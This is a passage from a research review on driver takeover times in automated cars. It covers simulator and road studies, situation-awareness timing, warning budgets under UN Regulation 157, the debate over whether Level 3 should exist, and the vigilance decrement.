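Real takeover times can have an even longer tail. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, half of the monitoring drivers' times fell within a band 1.6 seconds wide around the median of 4.6 seconds. Under a log-normal curve that matches this band, the longest of roughly 300 takeovers would take about 9 seconds, but the longest took 25.7 seconds. Such a long takeover probably has a different cause from ordinary slowness. The driver may have missed the request or decided to wait, and a curve fitted to typical drivers doesn't show how often this happens.

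Eriksson recommends designing for drivers between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as engineers commonly do for body sizes, instead of for the average driver. This is better, but still a weak safety standard, because one takeover in twenty would be too slow.

### How experiments affect the numbers

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that a crash will not hurt them, which could make them slower. To check this, Eriksson compared the monitoring drivers in his simulator with 12 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on two English motorways. The median takeover took 3.1 seconds on the road and 4.6 in the simulator, and the longest on the road took 15.4 seconds. But the Tesla drivers could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers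 had also had extra driver training, so the real danger may explain only part of the gap.

The thesis reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times as evidence that simulators are valid. This evidence is weaker than it appears because Eriksson first sorted both sets from shortest to longest, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with most times short and a few very long, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator is also slow on the road.

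Practice and expectation make drivers take over faster. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers went through several conditions, and Zhang and colleagues found that a driver's second takeover is about one second faster than the first. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports that drivers also became quicker with experience on real roads, in a study of 20 people who drove a car with simulated automation through rush-hour traffic near San Francisco. Participants also know they are in an experiment, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, so they have reason to expect something to happen. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months has neither the recent practice nor the expectation.

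The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. If the car hits the obstacle after 7 seconds, no takeover time can be longer than 7 seconds. A condition in which three of 20 drivers fail to respond can therefore have the same average as one in which all 20 respond in time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these drivers out makes the published means too short. For safety, the number of drivers who failed to respond in time matters at least as much as the mean.

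The fastest takeover times on public roads come from professional test drivers. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report each disengagement, that is, each time the car leaves autonomous mode. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed the early reports and found that after a system failure, Google's test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to assume control and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84. Favarò and co-authors later examined 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the average that Zhang and colleagues found.

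The drivers are a more obvious explanation for this than the one Liang and colleagues give, that real cars and simulators can produce quite different results. Test drivers have formal training and constantly watch the road rather than a film or magazine, so they resemble ideal Level 2 drivers much more than Level 3 drivers. Even so, the standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, so some of these drivers must have taken several times as long as others.

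More recent disengagement reports can't answer this question. Only early versions of the reports had to state the driver's response time, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that the human driver initiated 86 percent of disengagements on average in the reports for 2022 and 2023. In some of these cases the driver was only being cautious. When a driver steps in before the car asks for help, there is no takeover request from which to time the response.

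## How long it takes to understand the situation and steady the car

Takeover time ends with the first deliberate steering or braking input. The driver may not yet know what is around the car then, and the car may still be approaching the hazard. Understanding the traffic takes several seconds longer than reaching for the brake, and the driver can take even longer to steer steadily.

### How knowledge of the traffic builds up

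Endsley's widely used model divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) studied how quickly people manage perception. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's point of view. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or equally fast.

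Some facts took longer to pick up than others. Errors in judging the cars' lanes fell between 1 and 3 seconds and then levelled off. Judgements of the number of cars improved up to about 7 seconds, and judgements of their positions up to about 12. Judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Participants' eye movements suggest why. In the first few seconds, they divided their gaze about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they glanced at the mirrors less often, and Lu and colleagues think the participants had located the cars by then and were tracking them. Speed has to come last because it is visible only as a change in position.

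The 7-second figure is less certain than it looks, because counts still improved moderately between 7 and 20 seconds. That improvement narrowly missed significance, but Lu and colleagues had set a strict threshold because they were making 15 comparisons. Even so, *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) summarizes earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. That fits the counts in the 2017 experiment, but not the positions or speeds.

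The 20-second figure for relative speed, however, probably overstates the problem. The other cars were at most 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) faster or slower than the participant's, and some differed by only half that. A car that is 1.25 m/s faster gains 4 metres in 3 seconds, which is hard to see in a mirror, and 25 metres in 20 seconds. A car that is 60 km/h faster gains 50 metres in 3 seconds, and a driver would probably notice it much sooner.

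In other respects the task was easier than a takeover. Participants were already looking at the screen when the clip began, had nothing to put down and did not have to decide or do anything. They also did not have to work out which cars mattered, so the experiment provides little evidence about comprehension.

### Hidden hazards and late mirror checks

Drivers also have to anticipate hazards they cannot see yet, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers worked on a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Judging by their eye movements, drivers in a comparison group who drove manually throughout detected nearly 40 percent more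 hazards than those given 4 seconds.

According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazards as reliably as the manual drivers did. The experimenters tested 6 and 8 seconds but nothing in between, so the threshold could be slightly lower. In most experiments the average takeover time is under 4 seconds, so a driver can take over promptly by the usual measure and still miss a hazard that a manual driver would have spotted.

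In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the steps of a takeover in a simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. Some of them played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. After the alert, 90 percent of these players had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. It took 12 to 15 seconds for them to first glance at the mirror and the speedometer, so some of them must have driven for several seconds without knowing their exact speed or what was behind them.

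These times are much longer than the 2 or 3 seconds typical of takeover experiments, partly because they describe slow drivers rather than average ones. The car also kept driving safely until the driver switched the automation off, so drivers had less reason to hurry. In the BMW experiment, drivers had to get around an accident and first checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds on average.

A late glance in the mirror is also an imperfect sign of poor awareness. The distracted drivers glanced up to 5 seconds later than manual drivers who heard a warning at the same point. By subtraction, the slower manual drivers must have taken at least 7 to 10 seconds to look, perhaps because they already knew what was behind them. The distracted drivers also braked for a critical event as promptly as the manual drivers and kept as much distance from the car in front. They seem to have lacked an overview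 of the traffic, but they could still respond to a visible hazard.

The British Department for Transport cites *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2018) as finding a similar delay in mirror and speedometer checks among distracted drivers. In the department's own experiment, *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people took over driving in two simulators after activities such as watching a film, doing a puzzle or pretending to eat popcorn. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked the mirrors. They may have been careless, but they also had little need for the mirrors, since the scenarios only required them to slow down for roadworks or speed up as congestion cleared.

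### Steadying the car

Steering also takes time to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 drivers on a gently curving simulated motorway with a speed limit of 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes, whatever the driver was doing. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver drove manually for about a minute before the automation came back on.

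After both kinds of switch-off, drivers made few quick steering corrections for about 10 seconds. The corrections and the car's swaying within the lane then increased sharply, and steering became steady only 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. The clearest difference between the two drives was that drivers made more steering corrections when the switch-off came at a fixed interval. Merat and colleagues interpret this as better control, although the car's swaying did not differ significantly. Drivers' gaze was fairly steady after a fixed interval, but it remained erratic for up to 40 seconds when the automation had switched off because of their inattention.

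This does not mean that people cannot control a car for the first 40 seconds after automation ends. The car swayed very little in the first 10 seconds, and without steering it would soon have left a curving lane. Drivers probably steered gently at first and then overcorrected. They may also have been slow to realise that they were in control. Merat and colleagues describe a small panel that was lit while the automation was on, but mention no sound when it switched off.

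Steering settled much sooner in another simulator experiment, reported in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, in which drivers did receive takeover requests. Steering-angle variability did not change significantly after about 8 seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of stress or alertness, was still changing at 12 seconds, so drivers may take longer to settle than their steering does.

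Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, tested whether more notice helps, with 16 drivers in a simulated traffic jam moving at 40 mph. The car handed over control either 5 or 50 seconds after the alert, and drivers could not take over any earlier. The traffic cleared just before the handover, so the natural response was to speed up. Drivers with 50 seconds of notice sped up sooner and averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute of manual driving, compared with 60.7 mph for those with 5 seconds. By the end of the minute, the difference in speed had mostly disappeared.

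Surprisingly, only the drivers who had no game to play during automation were unsteady in the lane. They wandered at first, and after the 5-second handover they took up to 25 seconds to settle. Playing Tetris may have kept the other drivers alert. Pampel and colleagues also suggest that the drivers without a game may have turned the wheel to try to take over before the car would let them. In that case, some of the unsteadiness came from the unusual handover and would not occur in a car that lets the driver take over at any time. With only 16 drivers, the difference could also be chance.

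### Closing gaps on real roads

A few unsteady seconds matter more when the hazard is closer. Researchers often express how close the hazard is as time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 40 metres behind another and travelling 10 m/s faster would hit it in 4 seconds if neither changed speed.

The largest set of takeovers from everyday driving comes from Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, each covering the 10 seconds before and after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, leaving 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car.

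In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Half of the closing conflicts took more than about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter took more than 5.

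Time to collision can keep falling even when the driver responds at once. Suppose the driver in the example above starts braking at a steady 2 m/s² the moment the automation switches off, while the car ahead keeps its speed.

| Time since switch-off | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 1 s | 31 m | 8 m/s | 3.9 s |
| 2 s | 24 m | 6 m/s | 4.0 s |
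| 3 s | 19 m | 4 m/s | 4.8 s |
| 4 s | 16 m | 2 m/s | 8.0 s |
| 5 s | 15 m | 0 m/s | no longer closing |

Time to collision reaches its minimum after 1.1 seconds, although the driver reacted instantly, braked gently and never came closer than 15 metres. This harmless event would still count towards the 78.5 percent. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision starts to rise only once the braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. In the example, this threshold is initially 10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s², twice the 1.25 m/s² needed to avoid a crash.

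The finding is therefore better evidence of when the danger peaks than of how well drivers respond. The margin is usually smallest after the driver has taken over, so a car that stops assessing risk as soon as the driver touches the brake will often miss the point of greatest danger.

Some of the takeovers were dangerous. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases with small margins, unusual vehicle motion or strong driver responses, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of these approaches, the time to collision was below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30 percent, the recorded data omitted the vehicle ahead, showed it late or disagreed with the video. The recordings don't show which part of the system was at fault.

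These figures don't measure how quickly people respond to a takeover request, because Level 2 drivers often step in without one. The only common reference point is the moment the automation switched off, which the driver's own action often caused. In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the switch-off, though the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. The 1.2 seconds is the lowest point of a curve averaged over many events, not an individual driver's reaction time. The clips also leave out drivers who should have stepped in but never did.

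### What makes a good takeover

Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and sorted the measures of takeover quality into five groups: safety margins, speed and acceleration, position in the lane, steering, and braking. The most common measure was how much the car swayed in its lane, which 19 papers reported. Seventeen gave the minimum time to collision, and only seven counted collisions.

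No single measure suits every takeover. Minimum time to collision applies only when there is an obstacle, and swaying is a poor measure when the driver has to change lanes. Pampel and colleagues interpret higher speeds after a takeover as better awareness of the situation, while Kuehn and colleagues interpret their distracted drivers' lower speeds as caution. Both readings are reasonable, because traffic had just cleared in the first experiment and drivers were approaching difficult situations in the second. A review that pooled the two sets of speeds would therefore combine results in which higher speed has opposite meanings.

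The definitions also vary. Cao and colleagues found that some studies ended takeover time when the steering wheel had turned by 0.25 degrees, while others used 10 degrees. For the brake pedal, the threshold ranged from 0.036 to 10 percent of its travel. They propose common names and definitions, but say a standard still has to be developed.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) scored 466 takeovers by 57 drivers separately for reaction time, the drivers' own ratings and the car's movements. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the amount by which a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the situation. However, the spare-capacity scores came partly from questionnaires that drivers filled in after each takeover, and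 drivers might have rated a situation as easier because their takeover had gone smoothly.

Other evidence also suggests that people judge their own readiness poorly. In the experiment with traffic clips, participants who felt they had enough time did not reproduce the scene noticeably better than the others, although a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of about 30. This matters because, as Pampel and colleagues point out, Level 2 and Level 3 cars typically hand over control as soon as the driver steers or uses a pedal, so drivers must decide for themselves when they are ready.

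A fast response can therefore be a bad one. The clearest example is the Department for Transport experiment, which asked people to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Those using a phone often took over quickly because they hadn't stopped using it. Someone who first put the lid back on a pen took longer but was freer to drive. Drivers can also respond quickly by braking hard before looking, which puts the car behind at risk.

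Urgent scenes make drivers respond quickly and also force them to manoeuvre hard, so fast responses and rough driving will tend to occur together even if haste does no harm. This association therefore doesn't show that slower responses are safer. Separating the effect of haste from that of urgency requires comparing drivers in the same scene with the same warning.

The table below gives typical times for looking, touching the controls, understanding the traffic and steadying the car. The times cannot be added together because the experiments measured them from different starting events.

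| Step | Time | Clock starts at | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the road (mean) | 0.7–0.9 s | Alert | Gold and Bengler |
| Look at the road (90% of Tetris players) | 3–4 s | Alert | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Touch the wheel (mean) | 1.5–1.8 s | Alert | Gold and Bengler |
| Hands and feet on the controls (90% of Tetris players) | 6–7 s | Alert | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Know the other cars' lanes, number and positions | about 3, 7 and 12 s | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
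| Judge small differences in speed | 20 s or more | Start of clip | Lu and colleagues |
| Detect hidden hazards as well as a manual driver | at least 8 s | Alert | *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* |
| Check mirror and speedometer (90% of Tetris players) | 12–15 s | Alert | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Hold a steady lane position (5-second handover, no game) | up to 25 s | Automation off | Pampel and colleagues |
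| Steer steadily | 35–40 s | Automation off | Merat and colleagues |

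## How much warning a driver should get

An early takeover request gives drivers more time to work out what is around them and helps those who are slow to respond. But a car can only warn of a limit it has already detected, and drivers may learn to ignore warnings that come long before any visible reason for them. Researchers, regulators and manufacturers have chosen different compromises.

### What experiments recommend

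A budget of 7 seconds is common in experiments, largely because Gold and colleagues used it in 2013. In their review, Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The experiments differed in speed, in the manoeuvre and in what counted as a good takeover. Wan and Wu, for example, wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. They tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable.

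Liang and colleagues then subtracted the typical takeover time in each experiment from the recommended budget and called the difference the takeover buffer. In the ten experiments with usable data, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

The 6-second figure depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or even longer. Du and colleagues tested 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7, while Wu and colleagues tested up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. These results show that more warning helped within the range tested, but not where the benefit ends. Without the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the mean buffer drops to 5.3 seconds.

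### Whether a warning can come too early

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little warning, drivers brake and swerve violently or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget exceeds the takeover time, then level off. With still more warning, they decline because the request seems premature and drivers treat it as a false alarm or find the wait annoying.

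There is good evidence that drivers take over better when they get more warning. In a simulator study at Stanford, a voice told drivers that the automation was off when the car was 2, 5 or 8 seconds from roadworks. Three of the nine drivers given 2 seconds strayed out of the lane marked by the cones, and none of those given 5 or 8 seconds did.

The evidence that too much warning makes takeovers worse is much weaker. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts for the danger of false alarms, but they list that experiment as testing only 4 and 7 seconds of warning and recommending 7. Those times are too short to show what happens when a warning comes too early. Wan and Wu tested long warnings, but Liang and colleagues cite them as evidence that safety levels off rather than declines. Yin and Pan found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. On the Swedish test track, drivers with 18 seconds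 of warning steered around the obstacle earlier than drivers with 9.

A few results do point to a decline. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that wrote the meta-analysis) tested a system that gives a first warning and then a second. Drivers preferred 7 seconds between the two, and with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Li and colleagues offered buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and drivers liked 4 best. Both results concern preference or attention, and Liang and colleagues did not report more crashes with the longer interval in either case.

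Liang and colleagues present the curve as a hypothesis and expect only a moderate decline after the peak, mostly in comfort and efficiency. The false-alarm problem could still be real, because single-session experiments are poorly suited to detecting it. A driver would have to receive many early requests over weeks or months to learn that nothing happens for the first 20 seconds. So far, the evidence against short budgets is much clearer than the evidence against long ones.

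### Fitting the warning to the driver

A fixed budget gives the same warning to a driver who is watching the road and to one who is holding a laptop. With an adaptive budget, the car would continually predict how long its current driver would need to take over, based on the traffic, the driver's posture and where the driver is looking. It would issue the takeover request when the time left before the system limit had shrunk to the predicted time plus a buffer.

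Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) make the most detailed proposal for the buffer in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. They put 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h and had each take over nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. The request always came 7 seconds before a crash scene, which drivers had to pass by changing lane. Nobody crashed. After each takeover, drivers rated how it had gone and used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way.

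Drivers who had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first deliberate input were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk, and braked more gently than drivers with less time left. Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds is about optimal and that a longer one adds little.

The experiment doesn't show this, because everyone had the same 7 seconds. The buffer was the time left after the driver responded, so a driver with a 6-second buffer was one who had responded within a second. Fast responders may have done better because they were more skilled or more alert, and giving a slow driver a 6-second buffer might not produce the same result. The experiment also couldn't show what happens with buffers longer than 7 seconds.

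The slider answers are more useful. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted a longer budget. The preferred buffer, however, was fairly stable. Its median was 6.35 seconds for drivers who had responded quickly and 5.30 seconds for the rest. Liang and colleagues turned these medians into a rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less

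time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if the prediction is longer

For a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds, the budget is 8.85 seconds, so at 100 km/h the request has to come 246 metres before the limit. For a driver with a predicted time of 4.5 seconds, it is 9.8 seconds, or 272 metres. However, the rule gives a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds 9.35 seconds of warning, and a slower driver, with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds, only 8.4 seconds. A carmaker would have to smooth out this drop.

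The rule matched drivers' stated preferences with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. The gain is modest, and a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have done as well, since most drivers had said that 7 seconds was too short. The comparison also used data from the same experiment that had produced the medians. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no driver has yet experienced the adaptive budget.

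Predicting takeover time is the harder part of the problem. A predicted time is an average for drivers in a given state, so the buffer must also cover drivers who respond much more slowly than average. In the log-normal example with a mean of 3 seconds, one driver in a hundred needs more than 8.1 seconds. Under the rule, a driver who took 8.1 seconds would have about 1.2 seconds left to avoid the hazard.

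### What the sensors allow

An adaptive budget is useful only if the car detects its limit early enough. For a limit that the car has to see, the longest possible budget at constant speed is:

time budget = detection range / speed

With a sensor range of 200 metres, a car at 100 km/h can give at most 7.2 seconds of warning, whatever it predicts about the driver. To give 9.8 seconds to the slower driver described above, it would have to travel at 73 km/h or less. When a car can't give an earlier warning, it could therefore adapt its speed to the driver's state. Maps and radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment can also reveal some limits far beyond sensor range, such as the end of the approved road or known roadworks. Slowing down after the takeover request, as the car did in one of the experiments by Zeeb and colleagues, also gives the driver more time.

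The legal minimum for sensor range is below 200 metres at every speed. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving Level 3 motorway systems, which it calls automated lane keeping systems, in countries that apply it. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. The table compares the minimum sensor range it requires at three speeds with the distance a car needs to stop and the distance it covers in 7 and 10 seconds.

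| Speed | Minimum forward range | Time to cover that range | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² | Distance in 7 s | Distance in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 28 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 77 m | 194 m | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 130 m | 253 m | 361 m |

The minimum range is enough for the car to stop by itself, with 0.5 to 1.1 seconds to spare before it must brake, but it is far too short for a human takeover. If a stationary lorry comes into view at the edge of this range, an average driver who was reading would just be starting to respond when the car already had to be braking hard. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for stopping behind stationary vehicles and blocked lanes at any operating speed.

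### The ten-second rule

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It has to combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's built-in screens must stop at once. Within 4 seconds, the car has to make the request more insistent, including vibration if it is moving. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

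The United Nations text allows the car to act sooner in two situations. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car can start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. When only braking at 5 m/s² or more can prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, either braking as hard as necessary or swerving.

The BMW experiment illustrates the second exception. Drivers in the group with less warning were 167 metres from the crashed vehicles when the alert sounded. At 120 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 111 metres to stop, so an approved car would have had to start emergency braking within 1.7 seconds. The drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average.

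The car must therefore normally wait at least 10 seconds after issuing a takeover request before it starts to stop, but a hazard may be less than 10 seconds away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the driver gets longer, because the car must issue the request early enough to finish stopping before the exit. At a constant 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait, and stopping at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres and 9 seconds, so the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit. For an event it could not foresee, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however close it is.

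The 10-second rule appears unchanged since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks amendments, lists four later supplements up to June 2025. Its summaries mention data recording, electromagnetic interference, restarting the system and lane changes, but not this rule.

A ten-second warning is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, and 90 percent of the Tetris players in the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues took over within 7 to 8 seconds. But three drivers on the Swedish test track needed at least ten seconds, and some of the Tetris players had still not checked the mirror and the speedometer by then.

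Other parts of the regulation are meant to prevent very slow takeovers. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. If it finds no adequate sign of availability within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who dozes off should therefore get a request well before the car reaches a limit. The car also has to check that the driver is attentive before it treats a hand on the wheel as a takeover. Looking at the road or the mirrors is enough to pass, although a driver can look at the road without yet understanding the situation.

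Some manufacturers use the same figure. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control, according to Liang and colleagues. If the driver misses the deadline, the car slows down with its hazard lights on. This is much safer than leaving the car uncontrolled, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

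### Whether Level 3 should exist

Thomas Sheridan and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that Level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, was not a sensible target for development. That definition made the human the fallback, which they took to mean that the automation switches off some time after asking the driver to take over, whether or not the driver has done so. They compared this with a design that makes the same request but keeps control until the driver takes over and, if the driver doesn't, brings the car to a safe state as best it can.

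Their argument uses expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let p be the probability that the driver takes over in time, a the benefit when the driver does, b the benefit when the car handles the situation itself, and c the cost when nobody is in control. Then:

U(switch off) = a p − c (1 − p)

U(keep control) = a p + b (1 − p)

The second design is better by (b + c)(1 − p), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond. If 2 percent fail, the first design leaves 20 cars in every 1,000 requests with nobody in control, while in the second design those 20 cars try to stop safely. Inagaki and Sheridan also considered letting the driver refuse the request. This is better than switching off regardless, because a driver who feels unable to cope can say so, but worse than keeping control, because a driver who doesn't respond is still left in a car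 nobody is driving.

Most of the dispute is about the assumptions behind the mathematics. One is that p is the same in both designs. Drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may feel less need to respond, which would reduce the advantage. But if an uncontrolled car at motorway speed is far worse than an unnecessary stop, p would have to fall a long way to reverse the ranking. Another assumption is that the car can do something useful when it reaches its limit. After a sensor failure it may be able to do little more than brake in its lane, so b could be small, but the result holds as long as this is better than no control at all.

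Inagaki and Sheridan rejected a further objection, that a car that can always bring itself to safety is already a Level 4 car and so Level 3 has no purpose. Their design relies on the driver to respond and stops the car only as a backup, whereas Level 4 doesn't rely on the driver's response. They proposed either adding a level between 3 and 4 or rewriting Level 3 to include the backup. SAE revised its *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* in 2021, but Level 3 still relies on a human as the fallback. UN Regulation No. 157 is closer to their proposal because it requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the driver doesn't respond. Their criticism therefore applies more to the 2016 definition than to cars approved under the regulation.

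Driver behaviour led some companies to reject automation that relies on a person to take over. In 2013 Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, let employees use a prototype of this kind on motorways. Cameras showed them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. The company stopped developing systems that needed a handover and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

The case for Level 3 is that it gives drivers free time on the most monotonous roads, without waiting for a car that can drive everywhere. It also makes the car responsible for handling emergencies, so safety depends less on whether the driver is paying attention. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, says these systems let drivers safely hand over control on motorway-type roads. But when GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles,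 discussed raising their speed limit to 130 km/h, the Swiss expert opposed the change, and the experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals.

### The market in late 2026

In Europe, manufacturers are retreating from Level 3. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW is not offering its system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is continuing development. The German trade magazine Autohaus reports in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* that Mercedes-Benz is also giving up Level 3 for now.

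Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 technology was ready but never brought it to market. It shelved the system because of costs, technical challenges and uncertain demand, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The article also cites the data company Mobility Global, which blames the limited conditions in which Level 3 works, its high cost and how rarely drivers use it. When responsibility shifts from the driver to the car, the manufacturer has to pay for backup systems and extensive testing and accept more legal risk.

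These reasons are mainly commercial and are not evidence that drivers took over too slowly. Takeover time still affects sales, because a system that can be used only where it can wait 10 seconds for a driver, and stop safely if nobody responds, will be available on fewer journeys and so harder to sell.

Other manufacturers are still pursuing this level of automation. Volkswagen is preparing its system for China, and General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would let drivers stop watching the road in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ.

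BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis are putting their resources into more capable Level 2 systems instead. Chilton (2026) reports in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* that BMW's next version will give more help on city streets and country roads, starting in Germany in 2027. Such a system can work in many more places because the driver is still responsible for watching the road. The 10-second rule for Level 3 does not protect that driver, who may have to notice a problem without any alert.

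## How detection declines during a long watch

A Level 2 driver has to notice rare failures during long stretches of uneventful driving, which psychologists call a vigilance task. They have known since the 1940s that people get worse at such tasks as the watch goes on. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, can begin within half an hour, which is shorter than many motorway journeys. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and the rival explanations imply different remedies.

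### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate.

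Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar screen and published his results in 1948. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report each skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Observers who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Another group was told to expect a telephone message during the watch. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when a caller encouraged them to try harder. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then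 and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

The telephone result is hard to interpret because the call interrupted the task, ended the wait for the message and encouraged the observer all at once. Since the danger-zone warning had no effect, the interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement.

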